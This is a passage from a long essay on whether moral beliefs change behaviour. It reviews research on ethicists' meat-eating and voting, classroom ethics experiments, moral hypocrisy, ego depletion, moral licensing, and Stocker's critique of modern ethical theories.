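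If moral belief changes what people do, moral identity should predict behaviour well. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, combined 111 studies and found a correlation of .22, with a 95% confidence interval from .19 to .25. Suppose that half of all people have a strong moral identity and that half of all people stop to help a stranger. A correlation of .22 would then mean that 61% of those with a strong moral identity stop, compared with 39% of the rest. The difference is real, but it wouldn't help much in guessing whether a particular person will stop.

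The true figure may be lower. Studies that relied entirely on self-reports found larger correlations, perhaps because someone who likes to think of herself as kind will say both that kindness matters to her and that she is always helping people. Hertz and Krettenauer also found that moral identity predicts behaviour no better than other psychological measures do. This is disappointing because Blasi introduced moral identity to explain why moral reasoning predicts behaviour so modestly.

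### Ethics professors at dinner

Ethicists provide a more direct test, because they hold views about particular acts and have spent years thinking about them. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) is based on a questionnaire sent in 2009 to 980 professors in five American states, of whom 573 replied. The professors first rated various acts from very morally bad to very morally good, and then described their own behaviour. The researchers could check some of the answers because they had state voting records, for instance, and had sent the professors emails that seemed to come from students.

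The widest disagreement was over "regularly eating the meat of mammals".

| | Rated it morally bad | Had eaten it at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Other professors | 19% | 45% |

Overall, 38% of respondents had eaten meat at their last evening meal, and the ethicists were almost exactly average. But individuals' beliefs were related to what they ate. Schwitzgebel and Rust found that 27% of those who thought eating meat was bad had eaten it at that meal, compared with 47% of those who didn't. Among ethicists alone, the figures were 27% and 52%.

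These results are more consistent than they seem. The share of people who condemned eating meat was 41 percentage points higher among ethicists than among professors outside philosophy. If people who condemn it are about 25 points less likely to have eaten it, the share who had eaten meat should be about 10 points lower among ethicists, and it was 8 points lower. *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat* (2009) reports that 70 of 187 ethicists and 75 of 165 professors outside philosophy had eaten meat. With groups this size, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points either way, so the survey could easily have missed a real effect of the ethicists' beliefs. The comparison with other philosophers is harder to reconcile with such an effect, since ethicists condemned eating meat more often but had eaten it slightly more often, though this could also be chance.

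The difference between individuals doesn't prove that belief changes behaviour either, since someone who never much liked beef may find it easy to condemn eating it. In *Young Female Philosophers Must Feel Bad About All That Meat They Eat* (Schwitzgebel, 2010), 78% of professors who never ate mammals said that eating them was bad, compared with 32% of those who sometimes did. But among the professors who ate mammals, those who thought it was bad seemed to do so just as often as the others. Professors who condemned meat seem to have either given it up altogether or eaten like everyone else.

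Max would not be unusual. Of the ethicists, 60% rated eating meat as bad and only 27% said they ate none, so more than half of those who condemned it ate it at least sometimes. Some of them may still have been acting consistently with their view, since the question was about eating meat regularly and they may have eaten it only occasionally.

### Votes, mothers and emails

The connection between belief and behaviour varied widely by issue. In this table, 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one.

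| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, from state records | .36 | .14 | .01 |
| Recent contact with one's mother | .13 | .45 | .09 |
| Not eating meat at the last evening meal | .28 | .17 | .24 |
| Being an organ donor | .27 | .41 | .22 |
| Share of income given to charity | .33 | .46 | .62 |
| All measures combined | .20 | .24 | .16 |

The combined figures are close to Hertz and Krettenauer's .22, and no group was clearly more consistent than the others.

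Most of these figures rely on self-reports, and the fake emails give some reason to doubt that those reports were accurate. Schwitzgebel and Rust found that of the 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email and had received all three fake ones, only 31% had answered all three. (Some said later that they had taken "student" to mean a student they knew.) Moral opinion made no detectable difference to reply rates. Professors who thought it bad not to answer students replied to 63% of the emails, and those who didn't think so replied to 61%.

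Schwitzgebel and Rust consider several explanations for the ethicists' ordinary behaviour. Moral reflection may discover truths that have no influence on what people do. Or it may mainly produce rationalizations, which would fit the voting results. Ethicists voted about as often as other professors, but their opinions about voting matched their own records more closely. We would expect this if something other than moral reflection determines whether professors vote, and ethicists then adjust their opinions to match. But ethicists showed the weakest match on charity, where we would expect just as much rationalization. A third explanation is that people with unusually weak moral feelings go into ethics, and studying it brings them up to average.

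Michael Sigrist offers a different explanation in *Why Aren't Ethicists More Ethical?*, published on the Blog of the APA. Academic ethics deals with impersonal questions, such as whether it is permissible to have children, and tries to prove answers that hold for anyone. Sigrist thinks being good mostly involves things like forgiving people and being kind to a difficult colleague, which require thinking about one's own life. On this view, vegetarianism and large donations are peripheral to morality, and someone could manage both and still be a horrible person.

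This may be why ethicists are no kinder than anyone else. But it doesn't explain Max, whose belief is about exactly what he does at lunch. The survey also found that nearly three-quarters of ethicists thought it was bad to speak to one's mother less than once a month. Yet 11% of ethicists said they did so themselves, compared with 5% of professors outside philosophy.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. On most issues, ethicists again behaved no better than their colleagues. Meat was the exception, because these ethicists condemned eating it more and reported eating less of it. But the gap between ethicists and their colleagues was much smaller than the gap between countries, with all the German-speaking groups reporting that they ate less meat than the Americans. We would expect this from Schwitzgebel's view about peers,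 but the second survey also took place about ten years later, when eating less meat may have become more common everywhere.

It is harder to say whether ethicists are better or worse people overall. Schwitzgebel and Rust gave each professor a point for each of seven kinds of good behaviour, and the three groups averaged 4.4, 4.3 and 4.5. On this scale, giving blood once in the past few years counts as much as answering students all year. In *The Conceptual and Methodological Challenges of Developing a Moralometer* (2025), Schwitzgebel describes work with the psychologist Jessie Sun on whether a person's total moral goodness could be measured. They considered questionnaires, reports from acquaintances, observed behaviour and physiological tests, and concluded that an accurate general measure is probably impossible, partly because people disagree about what counts as good and how much each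 thing should count. They think that conclusions about particular behaviours can still be sound, and perhaps some about differences between groups, if several kinds of evidence agree, which makes the figures on meat more informative than the totals out of seven.

### Teaching students about meat

A survey can't separate the effect of a belief from the effects of whatever led someone to hold it. To do that, researchers have to change people's beliefs and see whether their behavior changes. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) looked for research on whether ethics classes change behavior and found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities. Together they suggested no overall effect, but there was too little evidence to draw a conclusion.

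In a later experiment, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a video, and met a teaching assistant for a fifty-minute discussion. The researchers also obtained campus purchase records for 495 of the students, so they didn't have to rely on what students said they ate.

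In the meat group, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% before the class to 45% afterwards, while it stayed at 52% in the charity group. According to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, the students showed no sign of going back to their old habits in the two months of data.

This is the best evidence that teaching people an ethical argument can change what they do, but it is less clear that the teaching worked by changing their moral beliefs. After the class, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. If only those extra 14% had changed what they bought, they would have had to give up nearly all their meat to bring the group's average down by seven points. Probably some students who already disapproved of factory farming started acting on that belief, and others bought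 less meat without accepting the argument.

The students may have had reasons other than the argument to eat less meat. A student who spends fifty minutes hearing classmates worry about factory farms learns what her peers think as well as what the argument is. The video may also have put some students off meat. A defender of Schwitzgebel's view about peers could therefore accept the result and say that the discussion had slightly changed what students considered normal.

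The same team later tested how much the video mattered. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, 730 students read an argument for vegetarianism by James Rachels and discussed it in small groups, and half of them also watched footage of factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. About four in ten students pledged to avoid such meat for the next 24 hours, and three-quarters of those later said they had kept the pledge. Meat purchases again fell among students who had the class but stayed constant in a comparison group who did not.

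One class could influence first-year students even though a career in ethics doesn't seem to influence professors. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the students' seven-point drop is smaller than the survey of professors could reliably detect. The students were also hearing the argument for the first time, and nobody knows whether the change lasted ten years.

### Arguments for giving to charity

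Priya could change her lunch without spending anything, so asking people for money is a harder test. At first, Schwitzgebel and his colleagues couldn't write a philosophical argument that persuaded people to give more. In 2020, he and Fiery Cushman held a contest to see if anyone else could. The rules excluded stories, pictures, vivid descriptions and real people, because they wanted to test fairly dry arguments.

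In the winning entry, Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer pointed out that $25 can save a child in a poor country from going blind with trachoma, an eye infection. They then asked readers how much they would give to save their own child's sight.

In a follow-up that Schwitzgebel described in 2024, the researchers tested all 90 entries on about 9,000 people. Each participant read an argument and had a one in ten chance of receiving $10. Before finding out whether they had won, they decided how much of it they would give to one of six charities. On average they gave about $3.40. Arguments that mentioned children raised an average of $3.76, compared with $3.26 for those that didn't. Arguments that giving benefits the giver raised less than the others, and arguments that answered objections apparently did too.

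The best argument raised $4.88. It combined Singer's drowning child with an explanation of why people evolved to care less about strangers, and ended by comparing the prices of a mosquito net and a large cappuccino. But only about a hundred people read each argument, and individual donations varied widely. Even if all 90 arguments had been equally persuasive, luck would probably have put the best one about 75 cents above the average, so perhaps half of its lead was luck.

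Giving was also unusually easy. The money was a windfall that participants probably wouldn't get, and they could donate it on the spot. The man who believes in famine relief but never gets round to giving might well have been generous here, because he wouldn't have had to arrange the donation himself.

The researchers didn't ask whether the arguments had changed anyone's mind. A reader might give $5 because she now thinks she ought to, or because she is picturing a child with an eye infection. *Should we tell people they are morally obligated to give* discusses a similar experiment in which people who read a moral argument felt more obliged to give, but even those experimenters hadn't asked whether readers found the argument convincing.

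### Moral appeals

Governments and charities often use much shorter messages, such as a line on a tax form about paying your share. In *Forced to Face the Truth*, Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues (2026) combined the results of over 400 studies of such messages and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. This means the average person who received a message behaved better than nearly 60% of people who received none, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect. A second 2026 analysis, by Sylvia Xu and colleagues, also found a small positive effect, according to the University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact* (2026).

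Xu and colleagues found no condition in which moral appeals had a negative effect, whereas Frohly and colleagues found significant backfiring in 12% of studies. If appeals did nothing, we would expect only two or three studies in a hundred to show significant backfiring by chance. Both findings could be correct, because a type of appeal can work on average and still backfire in some of the places where people try it.

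People seem to respond to what others do as well as to what is right. Xu and colleagues found that appeals worked better when they mentioned that most others were already doing their part, and worse when they were pushy. Frohly and colleagues found that messages about what people approve of were more likely to backfire, and that information about the consequences of an action worked particularly well. *Framing Morality*, a review of 57 experiments, found that appeals are most persuasive when they fit their audience's values. An externalist would expect this, because on that view an appeal works only if it engages a desire the person already has. An internalist could instead say that people are more likely to believe a message that fits their values.

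Most of these messages remind people of a moral belief they hold. Nearly everyone who reads the line on the tax form already thinks cheating is wrong. If the reminder changes what they do, the belief probably influenced them less beforehand, perhaps because they weren't thinking about it.

### People who judge and do not care

These averages could not refute internalism, because that would require finding someone who sincerely judges that an act is wrong and feels no reluctance at all to do it.

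Psychopaths are the obvious candidates for people who make moral judgments without being motivated by them. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair asked offenders in British secure hospitals about moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people think that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that talking wouldn't be. The psychopaths in Blair's study didn't draw this distinction, and they seldom mentioned the victim when explaining what was wrong. An internalist could conclude that they don't understand what moral wrongness is, and so aren't making moral judgments.

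The psychopaths mistakenly treated breaches of convention as moral wrongs too. Offenders who hope for release have a good reason to condemn everything. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to remove this incentive by telling prisoners in advance how many of the acts on a list counted as moral wrongs. Prisoners with high overall scores for psychopathy then sorted the acts about as well as the other prisoners.

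This result makes it harder to say that psychopaths can't tell right from wrong, but it doesn't settle the matter. Someone could sort the list correctly just by knowing what other people condemn, and Hare thought that some speakers mean only this by "ought". Psychopathy is also a matter of degree, so a man who cares much less than most people about hurting others may still care a little, which is all that internalism requires.

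The philosopher Shaun Nichols asked students about a psychopath who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Most said that the man really did understand that it was wrong. Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri later found evidence that people's answers depend on what they take "believe" to mean. In a thin sense, a person believes something if he has stored it as true, which requires no motivation. In a thicker sense, he must also embrace it. If they are right, externalists have described the thin sense correctly and internalists the thick one.

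That would explain why each side finds its own view so obvious. We still wouldn't know what goes on in a psychopath, since a survey about words can only show how people use them. For nearly everyone else, the dispute makes little practical difference. Both sides expect Priya to feel some motivation to avoid the burger, whether it comes with her judgment or from a desire to be good that she had before the lecture.

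### How much, and for whom

For a student like Priya, the first classroom experiment gives the best estimate. A fall from 52% to 45% means about one meat purchase in seven disappeared, and the drop lasted for weeks at least. She could make this change cheaply, several times a week, and without anyone's help. There is no comparable evidence for expensive changes, such as giving away a tenth of one's income, or for people like Max, who has known the arguments for years and has a settled habit. The survey suggests that many such people keep the habit.

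The same average can also result from very different reactions. Meat purchases would fall by a seventh if every student bought a seventh less meat, but also if one student in seven gave up meat and the rest changed nothing. The professors' answers look more like the second pattern, since those who condemned meat tended either to eat none or to eat as much as anyone else. If students are similar, most of Max's classmates will, like him, order what they usually do after the lecture, and a few will stop eating burgers altogether.

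## Does the judgment hold or give way at the moment of choice?

If Priya orders her usual burger after Max's lecture, she may still think eating it is bad when she pays, or she may have stopped thinking so since she walked in. The difference matters because she shows weakness of will only if she still holds that judgment, whereas bias works by making her give it up.

Thero (2024), in *Two Varieties of Akrasia*, argues that desire sometimes interferes with a person's beliefs just as she acts, as Aristotle thought, but that at other times her belief stays clear and she acts against it. Thero's example of a clear belief is Augustine, who stole pears from a neighbour's tree in his youth and wrote in the *Confessions* that he enjoyed it because it was wicked. But Augustine was looking back after more than twenty-five years, when he had strong views about sin, so his account is not very good evidence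 of what he was thinking at the time.

It would be better to stop Priya at the till and ask. If she sincerely accepted the lecture, the six accounts of the gap predict roughly the following:

| Account | Conflict she feels | What she says about her burger | An hour later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete belief | Little | It's bad, I suppose. | She hardly thinks about it |
| Weakness of will | Strong | It's bad, and I should put it back. | Regret |
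| Flawed character | Strong, but less each year | It's bad (though the words mean little to her just then). | Regret, until the habit sets in |
| Bias | Little or none | This one is fine. | No regret unless her excuse collapses |
| Reasonable gap | Perhaps some | It's morally bad, but on balance I should have it. | No remorse |
| Low aims | Little or none | It's bad, but so is everyone else's lunch. | Little regret |

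Five of these six diners would agree that the burger is bad, so an interviewer would also have to ask whether Priya ought, all things considered, to put it back. If she had resolved to give up burgers, she might give almost any of these answers, since Holton allows that temptation often changes both a person's judgment and her plans.

### Batson's coin

The social psychologist Daniel Batson observed people choosing between fairness and their own advantage when they thought nobody would know. *In a Very Different Voice* (1997) describes an experiment in which participants had to divide two tasks between themselves and a stranger. One task could earn raffle tickets for a $30 prize, and the other was dull and earned nothing. Participants decided alone, and the stranger would never learn that anyone had chosen.

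*Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) reports a study in which 16 of the 20 participants gave themselves the better task, but only one said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do. On a scale from 1 (not morally right) to 9 (morally right), those who took the better task rated their decision 4.4 on average, and those who gave it away rated theirs 8.4.

Batson then told 20 new participants that most people thought it fairest to give both sides an equal chance, and left them with a coin they could flip. Ten flipped it, and nine of them ended up with the better task. A fair coin would produce nine or more wins in ten flips only about once in a hundred times, so some participants probably ignored the result or flipped again. Nine of the ten who didn't flip also took the better task, but they rated their decision at 3.56 on average, compared with 7.11 for those who took it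 after flipping.

Some of the flippers had won honestly, which might explain their high ratings. To check this, Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002), in *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives*, secretly observed how the coin landed. People who had cheated still rated themselves at 5.56, compared with 3.89 for people who took the better task without flipping.

In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) considered two ways the cheats might be deceiving themselves. The cheats might misperceive what they had done, for example by being vague about which side of the coin meant what, but labelling the sides made no difference. Or they might avoid comparing what they did with their own standard. To test this, the researchers put a mirror in the room, because seeing themselves makes people more likely to think about their standards. With the mirror there, people who flipped the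 coin no longer won more often than chance, and only 62% of those who didn't flip took the better task.

The mirror had less effect when the researchers left out the remark about fairness. Participants again favoured themselves to some extent, and some adopted a different standard. Four said that the most moral choice was to take the better task, and five said that there was no morally right way to divide the tasks.

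These experiments seem to contain both weakness and bias. The people who took the better task without using the coin still thought poorly of their decision a few minutes later, so their judgment probably held. The people who cheated with the coin thought better of themselves than they should have. If about five of the ten flippers won the toss honestly, about four cheated, compared with nine people who took the better task openly. By this rough count, most people who favoured themselves didn't need to hide it from themselves, and bias appeared mainly when the coin gave them a way to look fair.

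Another experiment suggests that some participants meant to be fair. Batson offered to have the experimenter flip the coin, which would rule out cheating, and 80% of those who wanted a flip accepted. When the dull task carried the threat of electric shocks, the figure fell to 25%, and half of the participants just gave themselves the better task. Batson calls this overpowered integrity, and it looks a lot like weakness of will.

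Even people who cheated may have known they were cheating. In the four studies of *Moral hypocrisy: Self-deception or impression management?* (320 participants in total), people were willing to let a coin flip decide how to share money only if they could fudge the result. People who had deceived themselves about their own fairness would have had no reason to avoid a coin flip they couldn't fudge.

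Sie doubts that the participants did anything wrong, even by their own standards. Suppose you kneel to help a stranger pick up her shopping and notice an expensive bracelet on the pavement. If another helper sees it at the same moment, perhaps you should toss a coin for it, but you needn't offer to do so with somebody who arrives a minute later. Batson's participants were similarly lucky to be the ones choosing. A rating of 4.4 out of 9 may mean only that they could have been nicer. If so, they fell short of an ideal, like Nadia, and the experiments show less about wrongdoing than Batson thought.

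### Judgments that change

All of Batson's ratings came after the choice, so they can't show what participants thought while making it. A 2012 experiment by Brock Bastian and colleagues comes closer to the moment of choice. They told some participants that they would soon be eating beef or lamb, and others that they would be eating apples. Those expecting meat credited cows and sheep with less of a mind before they had eaten any, so they weren't excusing something they had already done. Participants judged the animals rather than their own conduct, but someone who thinks cows have less of a mind will find it easier to eat beef.

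In 1958, Judson Mills asked schoolchildren what they thought of cheating, gave them a contest in which they could hardly win a prize without cheating, and later asked them again. The children who had cheated now judged cheating more leniently, and those who had resisted judged it more harshly. We don't know whether the cheaters' judgment softened before they cheated or afterwards.

If making excuses takes mental effort, people should find it harder when their minds are busy. In *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 150 students to judge wrongdoing in short stories, some of which cast the student as the culprit. Students normally judged themselves about half a point more leniently than they judged others, but those who were also trying to remember strings of letters and numbers judged themselves and others almost equally. This suggests that people first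 judge themselves fairly and then talk themselves out of that judgment, as the theory of rationalization implies.

But the students only imagined doing wrong, and the effects are implausibly large for such a small study. Sun and colleagues also found that a tiring attention task doubled the students' leniency towards themselves. That is surprising, because much larger experiments have found that such tasks hardly affect self-control.

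### Willpower as a resource

Those larger experiments tested the once-popular idea that people give in while knowing better because resisting temptation uses up willpower. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues put hungry students in front of radishes and freshly baked chocolate biscuits. Students who could eat only the radishes gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about eight minutes, while those who could eat the chocolate kept trying for about nineteen. Baumeister called the effect ego depletion. A 2010 review of nearly 200 tests put its average size at 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology.

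In 2016, 23 laboratories with over 2,100 participants repeated one such experiment and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which was indistinguishable from zero. Supporters of the theory objected that the task wasn't tiring enough. Kathleen Vohs, who had worked on the theory with Baumeister, then led a project in 36 laboratories with over 3,500 participants, which found an effect of 0.06. If willpower runs down in this way, the effect is far too small to explain why people break their resolutions.

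There is some evidence for depletion outside the laboratory. Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012) tracked people's desires through the day and found that the more often and more recently someone had resisted one desire, the less likely they were to resist the next. But greater exposure to temptation could also explain this pattern, since someone who spends the day in a bakery will both resist and eat more cakes than usual, even if her willpower never runs down.

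Even if the theory that willpower gets used up is false, people can still act against their judgment. Sam may have gone on drinking although he knew he should stop, but in that case we can't explain this by saying that he had used up his willpower earlier in the day.

### Temptation in daily life

*Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) describes a study that tried to observe temptation as it happens. For a week, 205 adults carried beepers and sent in 7,827 reports of desires. They said how strong each desire was, whether it conflicted with their other goals, whether they tried to resist it and whether they acted on it.

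According to In-Mind's *Yielding to temptation*, people felt some desire about half of the time they were awake, and about a third of these desires conflicted with another goal. People failed to suppress the desire in one in six of those conflicts. On these figures, they gave in despite feeling a conflict about once in every eighteen desires.

Weakness of will would explain these reports better than bias, because someone who had successfully excused a desire should no longer feel conflicted about it. But the researchers defined a conflict as seeing some reason not to act on a desire, and a person could see such a reason and still think eating cake was worth it. The conflicts also included cases such as wanting pie while on a diet, which needn't involve a moral belief. And the study can't count people who had already persuaded themselves that a desire was harmless, because they would have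 reported no conflict.

People were more likely to give in when someone nearby was already doing what they wanted to do. Chicago Booth's *Desire Dilemmas* suggests that seeing others indulge gives people a justification, which would affect their judgment, or at least reminds them of the pleasure, which would affect their desire. Hofmann and colleagues found that a person's surroundings mostly affected whether she resisted and whether she gave in, while her personality had more influence on whether she felt a conflict. This fits the reminder explanation slightly better, since a good justification should have removed the conflict.

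The study also changed how psychologists think about self-control. Exploring the Problem Space's *In a nutshell desire conflict and self control* reports that people with more self-control had weaker desires, felt less conflict and resisted less. They seem to rely on good habits and on avoiding temptation. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel, 2026) describes a similar idea, strategic self-control, which means arranging situations to make conflicts less likely. For temptations that people can't avoid, *Self-control in daily life* found that various strategies worked about equally well and that using several at once worked best. Priya would therefore do better to eat somewhere without a grill than to stand in front of one and try to resist.

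A later study, *Morality in everyday life* (Hofmann 2014), asked about morality directly. It signalled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada five times a day for three days, and each time they reported whether they had done, received, seen or heard about anything moral or immoral in the past hour. People reported immoral acts of their own, and were less happy than usual when they did. So at least some people judge their own act wrong within an hour of doing it, although they may not have judged it wrong at the time. Acts that people had convinced themselves were acceptable would not appear in the reports as immoral.

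Religious participants reported committing about as many immoral acts as others did, but they felt more guilt and embarrassment about them. The amount of regret therefore depends on the person as well as on what went wrong at the moment of choice, so regret is an unreliable way to tell weakness from bias.

### Moral licensing

Priya might also allow herself the burger because she gave blood that morning. Psychologists call this moral licensing and have two main explanations of it. According to the theory of moral credits, she feels that her good deed has earned her a bad one, but she still thinks the burger is bad. According to the theory of moral credentials, she has just proved that she is a caring person, so she no longer sees ordering a burger as a sign of not caring about animals. This second theory implies that her judgment of the act has changed.

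The idea became prominent with experiments by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller in 2001. Participants who first had a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were more likely than others to express discriminatory attitudes when choosing whom to hire for an imaginary job. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) puts the original effect at 0.87 standard deviations, which means the average participant who had rejected the statements would show more bias than about 81% of the comparison group. When many laboratories repeated the experiment together, the effect was 0.15, which reduces the figure to 56%.

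Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated another of the experiments with 932 Americans, some of whom first had a chance to hire a candidate from a disadvantaged group. Doing so had almost no effect on their later preferences about ethnicity, and in a scenario about gender the effect went in the opposite direction.

Attempts to combine the research have produced smaller and smaller estimates. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, found an average effect of 0.31 across 91 studies, but published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones. This is a sign of publication bias, which arises when researchers and journals leave disappointing results unpublished. Kuper and Bott reanalysed the data in 2019 to allow for this bias and concluded that the true effect might be zero.

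Ferguson and colleagues combined 217 results from over 31,000 participants. They found reliable licensing, with an effect of 0.25, only in studies that measured whether people went on to do something bad, such as cheating. In studies where someone asked for a small favour and then a larger one, a good deed made people more likely to do another. For instance, volunteers who had helped promote a blood drive were more willing to give blood.

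A 2025 meta-analysis of 115 experiments, with nearly 22,000 participants, tested whether licensing depends on having an audience. The effect size was 0.65 when someone was explicitly observing the participants and 0.13 when nobody was. Correcting for publication bias reduced these figures to 0.51 and roughly zero. The estimate for observed participants is very uncertain because it comes from only 11 results and 546 people.

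If licensing does need an audience, it probably has more to do with reputation than with moral judgment. Priya may order the burger without changing her mind about meat, because her friends saw her give blood and won't think badly of her. Hofmann's participants also behaved slightly worse after good deeds. Pacific Standard's *Searching for Everyday Morality* reports that they were about 5% less likely to do another good deed that day and 4% more likely to do a bad one. But nobody assigned the good deeds at random, so something else about those days may explain the difference.

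### Imagined and real choices

People often overestimate how generous they will be. In 2000, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning reported that 83% of students expected to buy a daffodil for charity in an upcoming campus sale, but only 43% bought one. The students may not have changed their minds about charity. Sie cites evidence that people asked what they would do tend to answer for an ideal world. People predict their own behaviour much better when researchers ask separately about an ideal world and the real one.

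Researchers use virtual reality to compare people's moral judgments with their actions. They often use the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers in this field. In one study, 20% of participants endorsed pushing the man in a questionnaire, but 70% pushed him in the simulation. In another, the two figures were much closer, at 41% and 54%. Participants had nothing to gain by pushing, so self-interest can't explain the difference. But they also knew nobody would die, and someone can push a virtual man while believing it would be wrong to push a real one.

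*Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* describes an experiment with real money and electric shocks. Sixty-one participants chose between options that paid them more and options that gave a stranger fewer shocks. At least a week later, they rated how much blame someone else would deserve for taking the more harmful option in each of the same choices. Hypocritical blame, in which people condemned others for profiting from harm as they had themselves, was very common. They may also have condemned the harmful option while choosing it, or they may have thought of an excuse that they didn't extend to anyone else. The researchers couldn't tell which from ratings collected so long afterward.

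### Dishonesty research after the retractions

For years, the best-known evidence on this question came from experiments on cheating. Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely argued in 2008 that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. If so, reminding them of morality should make them cheat less. In their experiment, participants who first tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles than those who recalled books they had read at school.

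*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* combined 25 attempts to repeat this, with 5,786 participants. In the main analysis, people who recalled the Commandments claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 more puzzles than the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A 2012 paper by Lisa Shu, Mazar, Francesca Gino, Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people are more honest if they sign a declaration at the top of a form rather than the bottom. In 2020 the same five researchers and two others reported that they could not replicate the result. The following year, the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the data in one of the original experiments, on the mileage drivers reported to a car insurer, and the journal retracted the paper. Ariely, who had supplied those data, denied fabricating them. Harvard later concluded that Gino had committed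 misconduct in research for this paper and three others, which journals also retracted. She denies the misconduct.

Both findings had seemed to show that people cheat partly because they aren't thinking about morality, and that a timely reminder brings it back to mind. Without them, that idea depends much more on work such as Tenbrunsel and Messick's experiment on ethical fading, which used different data, and Batson's mirror experiment. Batson's groups were very small, so his result needs the same kind of large replication.

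The evidence on how much people cheat is stronger. In 2019, Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 experiments with over 44,000 participants, who typically rolled a die in private and received more money for reporting a higher number. On average, people took only about a quarter of the extra money available by lying. Most people therefore hold back even when nobody can catch them, but these experiments don't show whether those who lied thought it was wrong.

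### A study that could separate them

Studies show that people sometimes give in while feeling conflicted, and that many soon condemn what they did. Studies also show that wanting something sometimes changes people's judgments, but the evidence is mostly group averages, which don't show how many individuals changed their minds. There is least evidence that people fail because they aren't thinking about morality. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often any of these explains a moral failure.

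To measure judgment at the moment of choice, researchers could recruit students who had already said that eating meat is bad, and stop a random half of them at the cafeteria till to ask three questions. Is it bad to eat this lunch? All things considered, should you put it back? Is it bad for the stranger behind you to eat hers? A weak-willed student with a burger would say yes to all three. A biased student would excuse her own burger but probably not the stranger's. A student with low moral aims would say that eating either burger is bad, but that she doesn't have to put hers back.

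The researchers could also run the grill on randomly chosen days. If burger sales rose with the smell but the students' answers stayed the same, the smell would be affecting only desire. The researchers would have to compare students they questioned with those they didn't, because a question at the till might work like Batson's mirror and send people back for the stew. Some students might also invent an excuse when asked, so it would help to question a few while they were trying to remember a long order number, making excuses harder to invent.

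## Is a moral theory at fault if people do not live by it?

If most people who accept an argument against eating meat still eat meat, the fault could lie with the people or with the argument. Perhaps a morality that nobody follows is badly designed, as a tax that nobody pays probably is. But if morality is more like arithmetic, people's failure to live by a theory doesn't show that the theory is mistaken, just as their frequent errors in sums don't show that arithmetic is.

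This complaint differs from the demandingness objection, which is about how much a theory requires people to give up. A theory might require very little and still give reasons that could not motivate anyone, or that would spoil something valuable if they did.

### Stocker's hospital visitor

In *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, Stocker (1976) makes this charge against nearly all modern moral philosophy. In his best-known example, you are in hospital, bored after a long illness, when your friend Smith comes across town to see you. You thank him warmly, and he says he was only doing his duty. You assume he is being modest, but as you talk, you realise he means it. He came because he couldn't think of anyone who needed cheering up more.

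Smith does what he believes he ought to do, for the reason his theory gives him, so there is no gap between his belief and his conduct. But something is missing from his visit, because he would have sat just as willingly with any other patient who was equally bored. He would have been a better friend if he had come because he liked you, but then he would not have been acting for the reason his theory gives.

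Stocker thinks the problem is clearest for an egoist who wants only his own pleasure. Love is a great source of pleasure, but loving someone means caring about her for her own sake, and the egoist can't do that while he treats her as a means to his own pleasure. A utilitarian who treats her as a means to the general happiness has the same difficulty. Adding love to the list of good things doesn't help, because someone who pursues love as a good could get as much of it from another person.

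Stocker concludes that people must either let these theories motivate them and miss out on love and friendship, or have love and friendship but be moved by something other than what matters according to the theories. He calls this split between reasons and motives moral schizophrenia, and regards guilt, self-deception and weakness of will as signs of a milder form.

Stocker doesn't think that harmony is always best, since the world would have been better off if Adolf Eichmann had not been motivated to do what he thought he should. He also considers the view that many duties can be fulfilled whatever the motive. Someone who keeps a promise only to protect his reputation, for example, has still kept it. Max's lunch seems to be like this, because if he chose the stew for purely utilitarian reasons, it would do the animal just as much good. Stocker's argument may explain why people don't live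 by a theory when they are with their friends, but it doesn't explain why they don't live by it when they choose what to eat in a cafeteria.

### What is possible for creatures like us

The philosopher Owen Flanagan proposed a more general test in his 1991 book *Varieties of Moral Personality*. A moral theory should prescribe only character, ways of deciding and behaviour that are possible "for creatures like us", or that we perceive to be possible. A theory that required people to work out how each of their actions would affect everyone on earth would fail, because nobody can do this.

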